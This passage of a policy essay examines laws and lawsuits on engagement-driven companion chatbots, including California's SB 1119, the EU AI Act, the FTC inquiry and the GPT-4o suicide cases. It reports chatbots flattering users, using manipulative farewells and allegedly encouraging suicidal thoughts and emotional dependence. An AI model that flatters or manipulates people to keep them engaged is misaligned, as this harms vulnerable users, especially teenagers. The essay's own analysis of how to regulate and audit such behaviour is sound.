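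These rules would prevent much of what companion apps do to keep people talking, including some of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues documented. But they don't restrict the training objective, so a developer could still release whichever version brings teenagers back most often. That version might follow every rule, never flattering users or asking them to return, and simply be more fun to talk to late at night.

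The flattery rule could still affect training indirectly. A developer that knew its users rated flattering answers more highly, and trained on those ratings without correcting for this, would have difficulty claiming it had taken reasonable measures.

The restrictions on data could matter more. An operator may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only to provide or maintain a service the child asked for, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal needs. The list does not include improving a model. A developer might argue that training counts as maintaining the service. It might also remove identifying details before training and argue that the restrictions no longer apply, because California's definition of personal information excludes properly de-identified data. If courts accept either argument, the restrictions will have little effect on training.

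Adults get almost none of these protections. The law lets operators either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone. From January 2027, operating systems will have to give apps a user's age bracket on request, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026). So most operators will presumably check ages rather than limit adults to two hours a day.

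The timetable also seems to leave a gap in protection for minors. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties seem to end on 1 January. If so, operators wouldn't have to give teenagers even the three-hour reminder during the first half of 2027.

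It is also uncertain which chatbots the law covers. Its definition includes those "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Chatbots that companies use only for customer service or productivity are exempt. The Assembly committee thought it essential to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, since people form attachments to them too. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the definition covers.

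### Rules about purpose and effect

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars certain social media platforms from giving under-16s "addictive features". These include autoplay, personalised feeds and, in Mondaq's summary, other features "intended to maximize engagement that lead to compulsive use". The test therefore considers what a feature is for as well as what it does, whereas California's rules on teenagers' chatbots currently restrict only the chatbot's behaviour. AB 1709 applies to platforms built around content from users, so it usually wouldn't cover a stand-alone chatbot. A companion character inside Instagram is a harder case, since the platform is covered and the character might count as a feature.

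The EU AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or techniques people aren't conscious of, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must also impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

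This protects adults as well as children, and a regulator that can show the effect doesn't have to prove that the company intended the distortion. But significant harm would be difficult to prove for most of the behaviour in this field. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective message kept people for about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye. One such delay would not count as significant harm. Ten a week add up to about 12 hours a year, but a regulator would still have to show that losing those hours significantly harmed the person.

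China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in December 2025, when it published draft rules for human-like AI services that covered both design goals and training data. Under the draft, providers could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or making them dependent, and they would generally need separate consent to train on users' conversations. However, a company can choose models by how often users return without stating dependence as a goal, so a regulator would need to know how the company selects its models.

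| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Posing as human; handling suicide without a protocol | Any limit on engagement |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Engagement that overrides safety guardrails | Engagement that overrides none |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Flattery, reliance and pressure to return, for children | Adults; reward signals; release measures |
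| California AB 1709 | Signed; starts in January 2027 | Features meant to maximise engagement that lead to compulsive use, for under-16s | Most stand-alone chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Persuasive design with small or slow effects |

### Inquiries into engagement

Regulators can investigate what a company optimises for even when no rule limits it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. Among other things, it asked how they make money from user engagement, test for harm before and after release, and use what people say in conversations.

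Outsiders can't answer these questions from help pages and privacy policies, but companies must respond to the orders. The FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, though, so it isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency has to protect any commercial secrets in the answers, and the public may see only a general report. The inquiry also concentrates on children and teenagers, although a company probably uses much the same process to choose a model for adults.

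### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over evidence about particular models. In early February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The cases involve ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Lawyers for the victims allege that GPT-4o put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety.

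*Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes some of the claims. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who also died by suicide, alleges that he had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. When GPT-4o returned, it allegedly told him that the newer model didn't love him the way it did.

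Consolidating the cases didn't decide whether any of these allegations are true. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that OpenAI's design choices contributed to each death or injury, which is much harder than showing that the company tracked return visits. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so his parents' case depends on earlier versions, about which OpenAI has published much less.

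A ruling in another case may help the plaintiffs. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case won't produce a final ruling on the speech question. If other courts decide that the output is protected, lawsuits like these will be harder to win and laws such as SB 1119 will be harder to defend.

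Litigation can change how products work even without a verdict. In August 2026 a large social media company settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and make major changes to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). But that settlement followed years of complaints about features that outsiders could see, such as endless scrolling, and they can't see the reward signal used to train an AI model. Plaintiffs may obtain records of it through the courts, but judges often let companies keep them confidential.

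### Publishing reward signals and release measures

Developers could publish some of this information without waiting for a lawsuit. The questions in Georgetown Law's brief on GPT-4o would be a reasonable starting point. They include which safety measures OpenAI uses, how the April 2025 update scored on them, what score a model needed for release, who approved the update, and whether the company told people that they had received answers designed to validate them. OpenAI now publishes the results of some relevant tests, such as the one for emotional reliance, but test results don't explain how a company decided to release a model.

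The most obvious thing to demand, the weight of user feedback in the reward, would be surprisingly uninformative. Weights depend on the scale of the scores they multiply:

$$w \times r = \frac{w}{10} \times 10r$$

A developer could multiply every user rating by ten, divide the weight on those ratings by ten and train exactly the same model. It could then truthfully report a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3.

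Disclosing what the feedback does would be more useful. A developer could train a smaller version of its model with and without user feedback, then publish the differences in accuracy, sycophancy and user dependence. For each release decision, it could publish the result of every measure in the live test and state whether anyone objected. For the April 2025 update, such a notice would have included the staff's doubts and the lack of a sycophancy test alongside the rise in return visits.

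Companies can reasonably object that their training methods are trade secrets. A detailed description would help a rival, and SB 1119 protects such information even from the public prosecutors who enforce it. But a list of signals and measures reveals far less than a full description of the method. Meta has published its reward weights for hearts, the results of eight live tests and the mistakes it made. It did so voluntarily, some time after building the models, and a law could allow a similar delay.

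Publication would also encourage developers to improve their published numbers by changing the definitions. If a law required them to report time spent, they could focus on return visits instead. Requiring them to report every measure they used would make that harder, if someone could check that the list was complete.

### Giving auditors access

Adam's Law will give independent auditors some access of this kind. They can see all the documents they reasonably need, but operators can protect their secrets by making auditors read the material on site or by restricting their notes. Auditors can't own a stake in the operator, and their fee can't depend on the result. They send their report to the operator, which passes a summary to the state's Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause, but it remains confidential.

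These arrangements largely answer the objection about trade secrets, though the public may learn little from the summaries. The larger weakness is that auditors have no clear duty to examine the training objective, because their job is to check whether the operator complies with the law, and the law has no rule about that objective. A thorough auditor might still ask for the reward signals to find out whether the company took reasonable measures against flattery.

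Audits will also be slow. The first are due by January 2029, with further audits every two years, while developers update their models every few weeks. Operators need an extra audit before a major update only if their own risk assessment shows a greater risk to children. That requirement would probably not have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's tests had generally looked good. A scheduled audit would have come months after OpenAI withdrew it.

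Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones such as OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford an audit. *AB 2023*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a closely related bill, records a startup group's complaint that the costs would be disproportionate and a children's advocacy institute's complaint that the bill was too weak. Adam's Law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, whose developers have been the most open about training for engagement.

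The industry's larger cost estimates are less convincing. In its letter opposing AB 1064, CCIA (2025) calculated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax. It reached that range by assuming that a law on children's companion chatbots would ban most practical uses, so the state might miss out on the main economic benefits of AI altogether. In its more modest example, 2,000 jobs leave the state, at a cost of about $44 million a year.

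Fines under Adam's Law could be much larger than the cost of complying. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a flattering update reached 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million if the violation was negligent and $1.5 billion if it was intentional. Fines this large give companies a good reason to test for flattery before release, and possibly a reason to avoid keeping records that would make a violation look intentional.

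### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would go further and require companies to act in the interests of the people who confide in them, much as lawyers and doctors must. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog made a well-known case for this in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), which predates ChatGPT. Such a duty would apply whether a company used people's chats as training text, trained the model to win users' approval or released the version that brought the most people back. It wouldn't depend on consent, so a company couldn't escape it by changing its terms.

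Lina Khan and David Pozen strongly criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's managers already owe loyalty to its shareholders, which conflicts with a duty to users when the business makes money by exploiting them. A court would also have to decide what users' interests are, which could be as paternalistic as letting a company decide.

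A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. For example, a law could forbid a company from releasing a model to raise use or revenue when its own evidence showed that the model was worse for users. The court would then examine the company's records instead of deciding what a good life is. But on its own, this rule would reward companies for not collecting evidence of harm. Lawmakers would need to combine it with a duty to test for harm, and perhaps to follow comparison groups for months.

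### Defining harmful engagement

Any of these measures would be easier to write if lawmakers could define harmful engagement, a point industry groups have repeatedly pressed. In its *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead. The bill then covered psychological harm to a child that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", but the final law covers harm that is "severe and reasonably foreseeable". This change excludes foreseeable harm that isn't severe, such as a teenager regularly losing an hour of sleep.

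It is hard to write a legal test that separates harmful chatbots from helpful ones. CCIA pointed out that AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot, which included asking unprompted questions about emotions, could apply to one that encourages a child to keep a journal, as many therapists recommend. Hours of use are no better as a test, because a teenager might spend two hours learning calculus. No one can tell from a single kind reply whether it comforted someone or made them more dependent.

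Comparing versions of a model is much easier than judging individual replies. Suppose auditors put 4,000 test conversations to each of two versions, and graders find excessive flattery in 5% of the old version's conversations. The auditors could reliably detect a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the new version, even if the graders disagreed on some borderline cases, as long as they graded both versions the same way. A law wouldn't need a perfect definition of flattery to require a company to explain or reverse an increase of that size. The auditors would have to keep some of the conversations secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

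The objection about user choice remains even with a perfect measure, because some adults may knowingly prefer a flattering chatbot. CCIA also argues that older teenagers have a constitutional right to receive information, citing the Supreme Court's decision to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. These arguments are strong against forbidding a warm personality that someone has chosen but weak against disclosure, because people can hardly choose or refuse a chatbot that tries to keep them talking if its developer doesn't tell them that it does.
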